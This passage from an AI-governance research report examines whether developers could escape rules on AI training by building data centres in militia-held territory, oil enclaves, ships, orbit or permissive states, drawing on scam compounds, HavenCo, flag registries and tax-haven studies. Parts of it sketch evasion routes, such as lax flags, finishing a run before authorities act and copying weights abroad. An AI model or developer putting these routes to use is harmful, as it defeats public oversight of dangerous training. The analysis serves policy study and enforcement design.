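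Interruptions could quickly cancel the saving. At $190 million for 90 days, the chips cost about $2.1 million a day whether or not they are running, so 11 lost days would use up the $24 million. Abkhazia's blackouts and Transnistria's gas shortages lasted longer than 11 days. When the power fails, a miner with a $1,500 machine loses some income and about a dollar a day in wear, and can wait for the power to return.

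Miners can also leave more easily, as many did when China banned the industry in 2021. They sell their coins to a worldwide network regardless of where their machines are, and they need few staff and only a slow internet connection.

Mining is therefore weak evidence of whether AI developers would go to such places to save money. An AI developer would go there to escape rules, and might pay extra to do so. Abkhazia and Transnistria are more useful as examples of what happens after a business that uses a lot of electricity arrives. Authorities in both territories welcomed miners when power was plentiful and turned against them when homes lost power.

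### Scam compounds on Myanmar's border

The scam compounds near Myawaddy are closer to a haven in one respect, because their operators went there largely to escape the police. Many are walled estates of offices and dormitories beside the Moei River, facing Thailand. Workers pose by phone and online as friends, lovers or brokers to draw people in other countries into fake investments. Some take the work willingly, but others answer advertisements for ordinary jobs and then find that guards will not let them leave. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminal groups might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar to run online scams.

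In 2017, a Chinese-born businessman's company and Saw Chit Thu's militia began work on Shwe Kokko, one of the best-known sites, as a joint venture. The militia had a long record of changing sides, but this did not deter investors. It had land and guns, and it controlled the border. The developers brought money, and the operators who rented the buildings brought staff and equipment. Much of what the compounds could not produce themselves came from Thailand, including electricity, fuel and internet access.

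Thailand had been able to cut these supplies all along, but it was slow to do so. Its provincial power authority cut power to two of the sites in June 2023, and the compounds switched to generators. Thailand took stronger action after a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, flew there for a supposed film job in January 2025, disappeared, and was found in Myawaddy. Chinese tourists began cancelling holidays in Thailand, and China's government demanded action.

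On February 5, 2025, Thailand cut electricity, fuel and internet links at five points on the border. The cuts removed only about 20 MW of electricity, some of which had served ordinary towns. Within weeks the militias had released more than 7,000 people from the compounds, most of them Chinese. The militias were also under Chinese pressure at the time, so the effect of the cuts is hard to isolate. Releasing workers was also a fairly small concession, since the militias kept the land and the buildings.

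The compounds kept running on diesel generators. Many got internet access through Starlink, the satellite service of the American company SpaceX, although Myanmar had not licensed it. Residents of Myawaddy, who had nothing to do with the scams, also lost Thai electricity and paid more for fuel.

In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam compounds in Myanmar. The announcement came just after Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds, and more than 1,500 people fled across the river to Thailand. Soldiers then began to demolish buildings at KK Park, and in November they raided Shwe Kokko. The army had tolerated the compounds for years while it needed the militia's help, so China's influence was probably a major reason it suddenly acted.

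The scam industry was much harder to remove than any one of its compounds. Satellite images showed construction at 14 of 21 compounds. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Scamland Myanmar* (2025) had counted 27 compounds along the Thai border, up from 11 at the time of the 2021 coup. Workers and managers who left a raided compound could start again elsewhere with little more than phones and a list of victims.

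Thailand and SpaceX could both affect operations in militia territory without sending soldiers, which suggests that outside suppliers have considerable power over a haven. But the compounds kept operating after Thailand had used most of that power, because they needed very little. A building full of phones, laptops and air conditioners can run on a few generators, and lorries can bring the diesel in among other goods.

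A large training site would suffer more from the same power cut than the scam compounds did. Replacing 130 MW of grid power with diesel would take about 26 tankers of fuel a day, and Thailand could have stopped those at a bridge far more easily than occasional drums. A site of 1 or 2 MW could probably survive on generators, as the compounds did. Internet cuts would disrupt a training run much less than a scam operation, because scammers have to talk to victims every day. An AI developer would need to worry most about whoever supplied its chips and spare parts.

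The scam compounds also show how long outsiders can wait before acting. Thailand and its electricity sellers had known about the compounds for years, and people in many countries had been losing money to them, but nearly eight years passed between the start of work at Shwe Kokko and the power cuts of February 2025. A developer left alone for that long could build a site in a year or two, complete the example 90-day training run several times and copy the weights abroad before losing power. Governments might act faster against a dangerous AI project than against fraud, but they would first have to notice it and agree that it was dangerous.

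### Oil and gas enclaves

Some oil and gas companies have protected billions of dollars of equipment in one place in the middle of civil wars, which neither miners nor scammers had to do. This is evidence against the view that conditions in a weak state would deter any business with a large plant.

Angola was at war for most of the years from 1975 to 2002, yet its oil output rose from about 150,000 barrels a day in 1980 to roughly 750,000 in 2000. The anthropologist James Ferguson used Angola as a central example in *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005), which argued that foreign investment in Africa "hops" from one guarded enclave to another and skips the land between. Much of Angola's oil came from offshore platforms. Companies imported the equipment, flew in skilled workers, and had little to do with the local population.

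Ferguson also pointed out that some of the countries with the worst reputations for government had attracted a lot of foreign investment, while others that followed the World Bank's advice on good government had attracted little. An oil company needed somebody who could sign a valid contract, and enough armed men to hold a small area, but it did not need a state that could run schools or police the countryside. Much the same might be true of a company with a data centre.

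Some companies in weakly governed territory have relied on foreign soldiers or hired fighters for protection. In the 1980s, Cuban soldiers helped guard an American company's oil installations in the Angolan province of Cabinda, even though the United States was backing rebels against Angola's government. In 1993, after rebels took the oil town of Soyo, oil interests paid a South African military company, Executive Outcomes, to recapture it. The rebels retook the town after the company's men left. Hired fighters could win back an industrial site, but to hold it the client had to keep paying them or find a government force to replace them.

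More recently, a failure of security in Mozambique interrupted a project of about $20 billion to liquefy natural gas. The French company now called TotalEnergies was leading the project on the northern coast, in a province where Islamist insurgents had been fighting since 2017. In March 2021 the insurgents attacked the nearby town of Palma and killed many people, including contractors. They did not capture the construction site, but the company withdrew its staff and suspended the project the next month.

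Mozambique's army could not restore security by itself, and Rwanda sent troops in July 2021. TotalEnergies lifted the suspension of its gas project in November 2025 and announced a full restart in January 2026. It expected the first gas in 2029, about five years later than planned, and put the additional cost at $4.5 billion. A gas plant can recover such losses because the gas remains in the ground and the plant operates for decades, whereas AI chips would lose most of their value during a five-year delay.

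A gas plant in Yemen has been idle even longer. TotalEnergies and its partners stopped production at the $4.5 billion plant, at Balhaf, in 2015 as the civil war spread, and had not restarted it a decade later. In Libya, Ibrahim Jadhran, who commanded guards at the country's eastern oil ports, blockaded the ports in 2013 to demand a larger share of power and revenue for his region. Most stayed closed for much of the next three years. The commander of a data centre's guards could likewise shut it down without damaging it, by blocking its fuel.

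These cases show that firms can run valuable plants in weak states, sometimes for decades, but that they accept the risks because they have little choice of site. An oil company can choose only among countries with oil, and revenue from a rich field may cover the cost of guards, delays and lost equipment. An AI developer can train the same model in Texas, Norway or Malaysia, so only the absence of rules would make militia territory worth the extra cost. That absence would have to be worth more to the developer than cheap power was to the miners.

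Oil enclaves are also less lawless than they look. The company normally has a licence from the recognised government, which allows it to borrow money, buy insurance and sell its oil openly. Angola's government could not control much of the countryside during the civil war, but foreign buyers accepted its right to sell the oil. A weak state keeps this legal sovereignty when it loses control of its land. A militia lacks it, so the oil industry is better evidence about weak governments than about places that no recognised government controls.

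A developer could put a data centre inside an existing gas enclave, which would already have fuel, a port, an airstrip and guards. That would solve more of the practical problems than any other arrangement on land in a weak state. But it would also make the developer a tenant of a company with shareholders, lenders and a head office in a country that can enforce its laws. Even a local government unable to inspect every village in the province could threaten to cancel the gas company's licence if the computers stayed on.

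## Sites at sea and in orbit

Treaties forbid any state to claim the high seas or outer space, whereas land that a militia controls still legally belongs to a state. A developer might therefore hope to find no government at sea or in orbit. In 2000 a group of Americans tried to run an internet business on this principle. More recently, companies have planned AI data centres on ships and satellites, mostly to get around shortages of land and electricity.

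### HavenCo on Sealand

Sealand is a platform on two concrete legs in the North Sea, seven miles off the English coast. Britain built it during the Second World War as an anti-aircraft fort. Roy Bates, a pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality. In 1968 a British court acquitted him of firearms charges. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) explains that the judge found only that Parliament had not applied the Firearms Act so far out at sea, and had no doubt that Parliament could do so. Bates's supporters still treated the acquittal as proof of independence. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, which put Sealand inside them.

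HavenCo's founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, wanted to rent out servers that no outside court or censor could reach. Hastings had tried something similar on the Caribbean island of Anguilla, but gambling and pornography were illegal there and a court could close his company. Sealand's ruling family agreed to allow almost anything except spam, hacking, child pornography and laundering drug money. In their business plan, the founders predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year.

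HavenCo found about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Lackey estimated that its hosting cost ten times as much as hosting on land, and few people had a reason to pay that much. Criminals could rent ordinary servers with stolen credit cards, and a publisher whose material was illegal in one country could usually host it legally in another. The Tibetan government in exile, an early client, later used a hosting company in Arkansas.

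Moving data to Sealand also did little to protect a customer that had offices and managers elsewhere. A court could order the managers to produce the data and jail them if they refused. Gambling companies had to incorporate in a country to take payments there, and they then usually rented servers there too. HavenCo was also exposed to courts outside Sealand, since its founders had incorporated it first in Anguilla and later in Cyprus, and had registered it to do business in England.

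HavenCo's connections failed without any government cutting them. The firm that provided its link to England went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, causing a two-month outage. The replacement satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection, and attackers sometimes took the servers offline for days by flooding them with traffic.

HavenCo had also promised Sealand's rulers large payments that it couldn't afford. In 2002 they refused to let it host a film-streaming business because they feared the United States would press Britain to act against them. That November they agreed to take over the company and restructure its debts. According to Lackey, they broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept his computers and never repaid the $220,000 he was owed. Roy Bates's son Michael disputes this account and says he too put a lot of work into HavenCo for almost no return.

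HavenCo's business plan had described a breach of contract by Sealand as unlikely. Lackey had no useful recourse within Sealand, because its constitution gave the prince the final say in any legal case. A foreign court might have helped, but it would probably have ruled that Sealand was not a sovereign state, which would have destroyed HavenCo's reason for being there. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed "not from too much law, but too little".

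An AI developer would have some advantages over HavenCo. It could train a model for its own use, so it would not need customers at first, and it could manage with a slow connection. But it would be installing billions of dollars' worth of chips, compared with HavenCo's few racks of servers, and it would have no better protection against the platform's owners. Sealand's owners also relied on British protection. Their head of security said in 2001 that Britain would not allow a foreign power to take the platform, and a British helicopter came to help when the platform caught fire in 2006.

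### Whose law applies at sea

Most new platforms would now fall under some government's authority. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, gives a coastal state exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and control over energy production from waves, currents and wind in that zone. Even before 1982, courts had upheld American and Italian action against would-be island republics off Florida and Rimini, and the Italian navy blew up the one near Rimini in 1969. *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, Grimmelmann's post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, lists four such projects that failed.

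Beyond 200 miles the water is usually too deep for a platform on legs, so a developer would need something that floats. A ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that has registered it. With a few exceptions, such as piracy, other countries may not board it without the flag state's consent. A data-centre ship that refused to register with any country would have less protection, because any country's warship could stop and board it.

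The owner can choose from many flags. Many countries run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships, often with lower taxes and fewer restrictions on hiring crew. The three largest, in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, cover more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. The Convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but an international tribunal held in 1999 that other countries cannot reject a registration because the link is weak. A developer could therefore register its ship in a country with no rules on AI training and few officials who understand the subject.

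A small flag state may still cooperate with larger countries. Private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries, so American officials know whom to call. In 2004 both countries signed agreements with the United States that let it board their ships on suspicion of carrying materials for weapons of mass destruction. If the registry doesn't answer an American request within a few hours, the boarding can go ahead. Governments could write similar agreements for AI chips, although none exists.

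Port inspections have made up for some of the failures of flag states. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled its whole cargo of oil. Fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to coordinate their checks on foreign ships, and other regions later set up similar systems. Inspectors hold a ship with serious faults until the owner repairs it, and can ban repeat offenders from every port in the group. They check ships from registries with poor records more often. Shipowners trading with Europe therefore have to meet the main safety standards whatever flag they choose.

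This system would do little about AI at present, because inspectors enforce treaties on safety, pollution and working conditions, and no such treaty limits what a ship may compute. A data-centre ship would also have no cargo to deliver, so it could stay away from ports for long periods, as floating oil-production vessels do. Operators of hundreds of tankers carrying Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil have kept trading for years under false flags or the flags of lax registries, despite sanctions and occasional seizures. They have found buyers and ports willing to deal with them, and a developer would also need willing ports for fuel and repairs.

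### Floating data centres

The floating projects announced so far are not attempts to escape the law. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) links them to local opposition to data centres on land, often over their use of power and water. Most of the larger ones would stay in port or close to shore, and they are still plans:

- Seatrium, an engineering company in Singapore, has designed a 30 MW data centre on a barge without engines, moored to a jetty. Bureau Veritas (2026), a classification society (a private body that checks ships against technical standards), approved the concept in July.
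- Mitsui O.S.K. Lines of Japan and Kinetics, part of a Turkish company that operates floating power stations, plan a data-centre ship of 20 to 73 MW by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese shipping company partners with Turkish outfit*. Data Center Frontier's *Kinetics and Mitsui O.S.K. Lines Launch Innovative Floating Data Center Platform* adds that it might be able to run while sailing.
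- Mitsui is also working with Hitachi on converting used ships, which would sit in ports or rivers. Each conversion could take about a year (MarineLink's *MOL, Hitachi to Develop Floating Data Centers from Used Ships*).
- Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, has designs for 50 MW and 200 MW. Another classification society, ABS (2026), has approved both in principle.

The sites that have run are far smaller. NetworkOcean, an American start-up, tested an H100 on a floating site with a 20 kW solar array in San Francisco Bay, well inside American waters, as ServerNews' *NetworkOcean запустила в заливе Сан-Франциско плавучий ЦОД с питанием от солнечных панелей* (2026) reports.

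Panthalassa, a company in Portland, Oregon, comes closest to putting computers beyond any country's waters. It builds floating machines that generate electricity from waves and use it to run AI chips on board. *Compute on the High Seas* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes plans to operate them hundreds of miles from any coast. The investor Peter Thiel led a $140 million funding round for the company (Rogelberg, *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center*, 2026). Thiel was also an early backer of the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating communities with their own laws, but Panthalassa presents the open ocean as a source of energy.

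The machines would be poorly suited to a large training run, because the chips would be spread across a fleet with only satellite links to the outside world. ITPro's *Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier* reports that the company intends to use them for inference (running finished models). Lawyers disagree about how far the Convention covers unmanned craft like these, because it assumes that a ship has a captain and crew. Either way, American courts could give orders to the company in Portland.

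A conventional ship would be better for training because it could hold all the chips. Samsung's 200 MW design would have enough power for the example site of 100,000 H100s, including cooling. Fuel would also be easier to deliver by sea than on a road controlled by a militia. If a gas engine generates 6.5 kWh of electricity from a kilogram of liquefied natural gas, supplying 130 MW would take about 480 tonnes a day, or 43,000 tonnes for the 90-day run. A large gas carrier holds roughly 75,000 tonnes, so one delivery could replace the daily convoy of diesel tankers.

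But the gas carrier would have a flag, an owner, an insurer and a port of departure, and any of the governments involved could stop the delivery. The data-centre ship would also depend on others. Lenders and insurers normally expect a large ship to have a classification society's approval, and only a few countries have shipyards that could build one this size. Once the ship had its fuel and chips, it could probably finish a training run before anyone acted. It would be much harder to keep the ship working for several years against the wishes of the countries that supplied it.

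### Data centres in orbit

The law leaves less of a gap in space than at sea. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and requires the appropriate state to authorise and continually supervise them. Under the 1975 Registration Convention, only a launching state can register an object, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility.

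A small country could still try to sell access to space. Around 1990 Tonga, which had no space programme, claimed 16 orbital positions for communications satellites and leased out some of those it obtained, but its customers needed somebody else's rockets to reach them. A country without rockets can register a data centre it has arranged to launch, but it needs help from a country that has them to get the data centre into orbit.

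Using a foreign rocket doesn't free a company from its own government's rules either. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American companies' use of radio frequencies in space, refused to let the start-up Swarm Technologies launch four very small satellites because they might be too hard to track. Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian rocket in January 2018. The FCC later made the company pay $900,000, but the satellites were already in orbit. An AI developer with billions of dollars at stake might consider a similar penalty worth paying.

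On November 25, 2026 the FCC approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for up to a million data-centre satellites. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX must deploy the first satellite by November 2033, half the constellation by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across or long, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Blue Origin and Google have rival projects. Five of the nine companies on a list kept by the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, are American and need the FCC's permission to communicate with the ground.

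Very little of this computing power exists yet. The American company Starcloud put a satellite with one H100 into orbit in November 2025 and trained a small language model on it the following month. *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing*, a post on SoftwareSeni's company blog, says that Starcloud plans a satellite of about 100 kW, then one of 200 kW. Starcloud (2026) told the FCC in its licence application that it wanted to train AI as well as run it. The example training run would need 650 of the 200 kW satellites.

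Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) expects slow links between satellites to limit orbital data centers to inference at first. It assumes that an orbital site would lose about 9% of its computing capacity a year because nobody could replace broken chips. Launching equipment costs roughly $1,500 per kilogram, and Forethought thinks this would have to fall to about $100 for orbital sites to cost the same as those on land. It thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's AI compute before 2030, but could in the following decade.

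Only SpaceX's Starship rocket is on course to make launches that cheap and frequent, according to Forethought. This would give the United States more control over large orbital sites than it has over ships, since it licenses both SpaceX's launches and its satellites' radio links. But these licences do not regulate AI training. The FCC's conditions for Starmind cover radio interference and deployment dates, and the commission said that even effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* reports that Elon Musk has promoted orbital computing partly as a way around regulatory bottlenecks on Earth. The bottlenecks it most clearly avoids are building permits and connections to the electricity grid. An American developer would still be subject to the laws on AI companies.

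Foreign governments would have more difficulty enforcing rules on satellites than the government that registered them. Inspectors can visit a ship in port or a building on land, but they cannot easily board a satellite to see what its chips are doing, so other countries would have to rely on records from the operator and its government. China already has 12 satellites in its Three-Body Computing Constellation and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on them. *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, describes the project as part of a wider Chinese military and intelligence strategy. China would have full legal control over a training run on such satellites and could refuse to tell anyone else about it.

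## States that could enforce rules but choose not to

A government can fully control its territory and still not restrict AI training. RAND's definition of ungoverned territory includes places where the state is unwilling to perform its functions, but its examples are mostly remote districts that the government sees little reason to rule. A permissive state has police, courts and an electricity grid, and could send an inspector to any building in the country, but it chooses not to adopt a particular rule or not to apply one it has.

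A state that could enforce rules but chooses not to would suit a developer much better than militia territory. Banks would be more willing to lend, insurers would be more likely to offer cover, and the government could refuse entry to foreign inspectors.

Some governments are permissive on purpose. Japan's 2025 AI law, for example, sets no penalties for companies that ignore it, because the government wanted to encourage AI development. Other governments have never discussed AI rules. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a government is unwilling to enforce rules or unable to, since a country without an AI law may also have nobody who could enforce one.

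### Why tax havens are usually well governed

Tax havens are the best-studied case of capable governments that attract business by demanding less of it than other governments do. *Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) classed about 15% of countries as havens and found that better-governed countries were much more likely to be havens. For a typical country of under one million people, the probability of being a haven was 26% with governance as good as Brazil's and 61% with governance as good as Portugal's.

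The working-paper version, *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006), uses 2004 governance scores for 209 countries and territories, including 33 havens. The havens come from a 1994 list of places with low business taxes that several authorities had already called tax havens. The governance score is the average of five World Bank measures: political voice, stability, effectiveness, the rule of law and control of corruption. It leaves out a sixth, regulatory quality, because some of the surveys behind it include questions about taxes. The world average is zero and the standard deviation is one point, which is about the gap between Brazil and Portugal.

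They then used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and controlled for income, population, region, UN membership, access to the sea and distance from the main exporters of capital. The result held when they dropped Africa, the poorest countries or all dependent territories. When they compared havens only with the most similar countries, the gap in governance shrank to about 0.3 points and was only borderline statistically significant.

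The working paper also gives average governance scores for other kinds of haven. The groups overlap, since some countries belong to several of them.

| Group of countries | Average governance score |
|---|---|
| Tax havens | 0.73 |
| Countries the OECD accused of facilitating money laundering | 0.51 |
| Countries with open ship registries | 0.38 |
| Countries that are not tax havens | −0.13 |

Ship registries may be able to operate under weaker governments because the ships, and often the registry's staff, are abroad. Liberia was both a registry and a tax haven when civil war wrecked its government. Dharmapala and Hines left it out of their main estimates as an extreme case, and including it weakened their result but did not reverse it. Foreigners could run Liberia's registry from an office abroad during the war, but a data centre in Liberia would have needed electricity on site.

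Good government may be a result of haven money rather than a cause of haven status. To test this, the two economists used the origin of each country's commercial law (British, French, German, Scandinavian or socialist) to predict its governance. Most countries acquired their legal system long before modern taxes existed, so haven status cannot have caused it. In this test, the effect of governance on haven status was at least as strong. But British law may also attract foreign finance directly, through shared courts, habits and professional ties, in which case the test would overstate the effect of governance.

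Dharmapala and Hines think well-governed countries become havens because low taxes attract more investment to them. They looked at American companies' assets in 60 countries in 1999. In the better-governed half, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 7% more investment. In the other half the figure was 1.6%, too small to distinguish from zero. A company that moves for a low tax rate relies on the government not to raise it later or seize the business, and badly governed countries cannot credibly promise that.

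An AI developer would need a similar promise. It has the most bargaining power before it builds, when it can still choose another country. Once several billion dollars' worth of chips are installed, the host can demand more. Economists call this an obsolescing bargain, and mining companies have often faced it. The developer would be less exposed than the owner of a mine that needs decades to pay for itself, because it could finish a training run in a few months and copy the weights abroad, though it could still lose the chips.

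### Doubts about the tax-haven evidence

The master's thesis *The obscure truth about governance quality and tax havens* (Flystveit and Øyna, 2020) objects that this research sorts countries into havens and non-havens although nobody agrees where the line is. Flystveit and Øyna reproduced the 2004 result. With 2019 data, governance no longer had a statistically significant effect in a simple linear model but still did in a probit model like the original. When they replaced the yes-or-no label with the Financial Secrecy Index, a continuous score from the campaign group Tax Justice Network, they found no significant link to overall governance, although low corruption still seemed to matter.

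This damages the original finding less than it appears to. The index measures secrecy, not low taxes, and weights it by a country's share of cross-border finance. That weighting moves the United States from 73rd place to second. Flystveit and Øyna also could not rule out that the linear estimates for 2004 and 2019 were the same. Their complaint about definitions is fair, though, and would also apply to any list of "AI havens".

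In *Overview of the Characteristics of Tax Havens*, Dharmapala (2023) regards good government as a precondition for becoming a tax haven, though he accepts that "tax haven" has no agreed definition and that comparing countries at a single date cannot firmly establish causes. Economic theory suggests that nearly all small countries would gain from low taxes on foreign investors, but only 31 of the 75 places in the data with under one million people were havens.

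Newer research follows countries over time. Dharmapala describes a study by the economist Sébastien Laffitte, who dated 148 legal reforms that helped turn 48 jurisdictions into havens during the twentieth century. These jurisdictions tended to pass the reforms after other countries in the region raised taxes or introduced new ones. If AI followed the same pattern, AI havens would appear mainly after large countries adopted costly rules.

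A country can also become a haven by accident. According to Dharmapala, some small countries have no corporate tax because they never set up the personal income tax that a corporate tax helps to protect. Multinationals can shift profits there even if the government never meant to attract them. Many countries could become AI havens in the same way, because they have no law on AI training when a developer arrives.

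AI havens would probably not be the same countries as tax havens. Tax havens are usually small because a company needs little there beyond an office and a bank account. Bermuda's electricity demand peaks at roughly 100 MW, less than the example site of 100,000 chips would need for its computers alone. An AI haven would need a government that investors trusted and either a larger grid or enough money to build one quickly.

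### How far companies move to escape environmental rules

The tax research helps predict which countries could become havens but offers little evidence on how many companies would move to avoid a regulation. Economists have studied this question most closely for pollution. According to the pollution-haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules drive dirty industries to countries with laxer ones. Most studies find either no effect or a fairly small one.

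In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, Hanna (2010) used data from 1966 to 1999 to measure how American multinationals responded to amendments to the Clean Air Act. The amendments led the regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The most heavily regulated companies did not send a larger share of this investment to developing countries, where one would expect the weakest rules.

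The OECD's *Foreign direct investment and energy prices* covers 3,364 listed manufacturers from 24 rich countries between 1995 and 2008. It uses energy prices as a proxy for environmental policy, since most climate and air-pollution rules eventually raise them. When energy at home became 1% more expensive relative to China, companies held about 0.5% more assets abroad. A carbon tax of $55 a tonne, adopted only in rich countries, would raise energy prices there by about 20% and the foreign share of a company's assets by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 27%. All the companies already had foreign assets, so moving was probably easier for them than for most.

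*Environmental regulation and FDI* (Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix, 2026) examined 79,696 investments between 2003 and 2018 and found that environmental rules had no significant effect on foreign investment overall. But in the dirtiest industries, stricter rules in rich countries were associated with more investment in poorer ones. In clean industries, new plants were more likely to go to countries with strict rules, perhaps because companies saw the rules as a sign of competent government or wanted a good reputation.

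Chiappini and Gerard (2025), in *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments*, found clearer support for the hypothesis in data on 111 countries. Countries with weaker environmental rules attracted more foreign investment, especially if they were emerging economies or more corrupt. Investors also responded more to a country's formal policies than to how well it enforced them. This would suggest that a state which openly declines to regulate attracts more business than one with strict laws and few inspectors. But Chiappini and Gerard had to infer enforcement from the gap between a country's actual emissions and the emissions expected from its mix of industries, which also depends on other things, such as the fuels available there.

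*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) concludes that environmental rules affect where companies put plants, but the effect is small compared with general trends in production. The usual explanation is that complying costs much less than moving, and that companies care more about markets, suppliers and reliable institutions.

Rules that require only tests and paperwork should have a similarly small effect on AI. If they cost a developer $20 million, that would be less than half a percent of the $4.4 billion that the chips and building cost in the example. A year's wait for electricity would probably cost far more, so a country would help a developer more by connecting it to the grid quickly than by excusing it from safety tests.

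Bans differ from other rules because a company cannot pay to comply with them. When China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, much of the industry left within months. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that in January 2022 about 38% of the world's mining was in the United States and 13% was in Kazakhstan. Most of the miners who moved had chosen countries with working governments, not breakaway territories. The researchers also traced about a fifth of mining to China, where some operators had evidently carried on. Kazakhstan soon ran short of electricity and cut off its miners that same month, so even a country with a working government may not welcome miners for long.

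### Few countries regulate training

A permissive state attracts companies only if other places are stricter, and few currently are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and territories and the European Union. It covers places that matter in AI policy but have no frontier developer, including Brazil, Chile, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The paper records each relevant provision in the original laws, guidance and strategies up to July 30, 2026.

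Of the twenty jurisdictions reviewed, sixteen had provisions on at least three of four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Several governments have set up bodies to test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find.

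Most of the rules also apply too late to affect a training run. Bans on what somebody does with an AI system were nearly four times as common as bans on what a system is able to do. Companies' legal duties usually fall on businesses that use AI or sell services based on it, often because a regulator already supervised them for other reasons. A data centre that trained a model and sent the weights abroad might never come under such a law.

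The mapping leaves out military and national-security rules, many of which are secret. It also leaves out Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Argentina, which all want to host AI data centres. It reports no rule where a researcher completed a predefined search and found none, so some rules could be missing. The mapping is still good evidence that most capable governments have not tried to control training on their territory.

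A developer that wants to avoid such controls therefore has many countries to choose from and can pick one for its electricity, climate or tax rate. A lack of AI rules could become a reason to choose one country over another if large countries began to require permission for training runs, particularly if the rule depended on where the training took place and not on which company did it.

### What overseas hosts offer, and what they ask for

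The Gulf states offer energy, state money and quick decisions. In May 2025, OpenAI and partners including the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster on a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would run it. The UAE needed American export licences to get the advanced chips it wanted, and it also agreed to invest in American data centres. In this deal, the UAE accepted more conditions from the US government than it imposed on the American companies.

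Saudi Arabia has considered giving up some of its legal authority over foreign data centres. A draft law it published in April 2025 would allow "data embassies", sites in the kingdom where another country's law governs the data. This would be an unusually clear case of a capable state choosing not to apply its own rules. Developers would not necessarily escape regulation, though, because the other country's law would apply instead.

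Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and it began approving a few again in 2022, on strict conditions. Many developers went instead to Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, which had cheap land, spare power and faster grid connections. Johor's data-centre capacity grew from about 10 MW in 2021 to several hundred by 2025. By late 2024 the state had become more selective and was rejecting about 30% of applications, largely to protect its water and power supplies.

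Latin American governments have offered tax breaks with conditions. In September 2025 Brazil's government issued a temporary measure known as Redata, which suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment. To qualify, a company had to use clean electricity, limit its water use, spend money on research in Brazil and reserve 10% of its computing capacity for the Brazilian market. None of these conditions restricted what models the company could train.

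Courts can also add requirements. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly reversed Google's permit for a data centre in Santiago and called for a reassessment of how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google dropped its design and said it would start again with a cooling system that used less water. Chile is a capable state with an active court system, and it regulated the building's effect on its surroundings.

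Argentina offers investors unusually long guarantees. Under a 2024 law, projects worth more than $200 million can get 30 years of stable tax and customs rules, with access to international arbitration. OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for a data centre of up to 500 MW. The guarantees are an attempt to solve the problem that Dharmapala and Hines identified, but Argentina has a poor record of keeping promises to investors. It seized control of the oil company YPF from its Spanish owner in 2012, and a foreign company may doubt that a later government will honour the guarantees.

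Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that American voters' hostility to data centers may lead companies to look for a "more pliant environment" in Latin America. Americas Quarterly's *Will Latin America Capitalize on the U.S. Data Center Backlash?* (2026) treats the same hostility as an opportunity that governments in the region could miss through poor execution. Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, recommend global partnerships and rebuilding Americans' trust in AI.

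### Whether weak AI rules have attracted anyone

None of these projects was clearly placed abroad to escape rules on AI training. Electricity, money and permits are enough to explain the sites in the Gulf, Johor and Brazil. Argentina is the host that comes closest to inviting this, because President Javier Milei's government has advertised light regulation of AI as one of the country's attractions. But it has also advertised cheap land, energy and a cool climate, and the letter of intent there does not oblige anyone to build.

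On the developers' side, the nearest case is Chinese companies renting computers in Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had gone there to train models on Nvidia chips that American export controls kept them from buying. They chose a foreign site because of a government's rule, but that rule restricted chip sales, and they would have needed a country where those chips were available even if Malaysia had regulated training.

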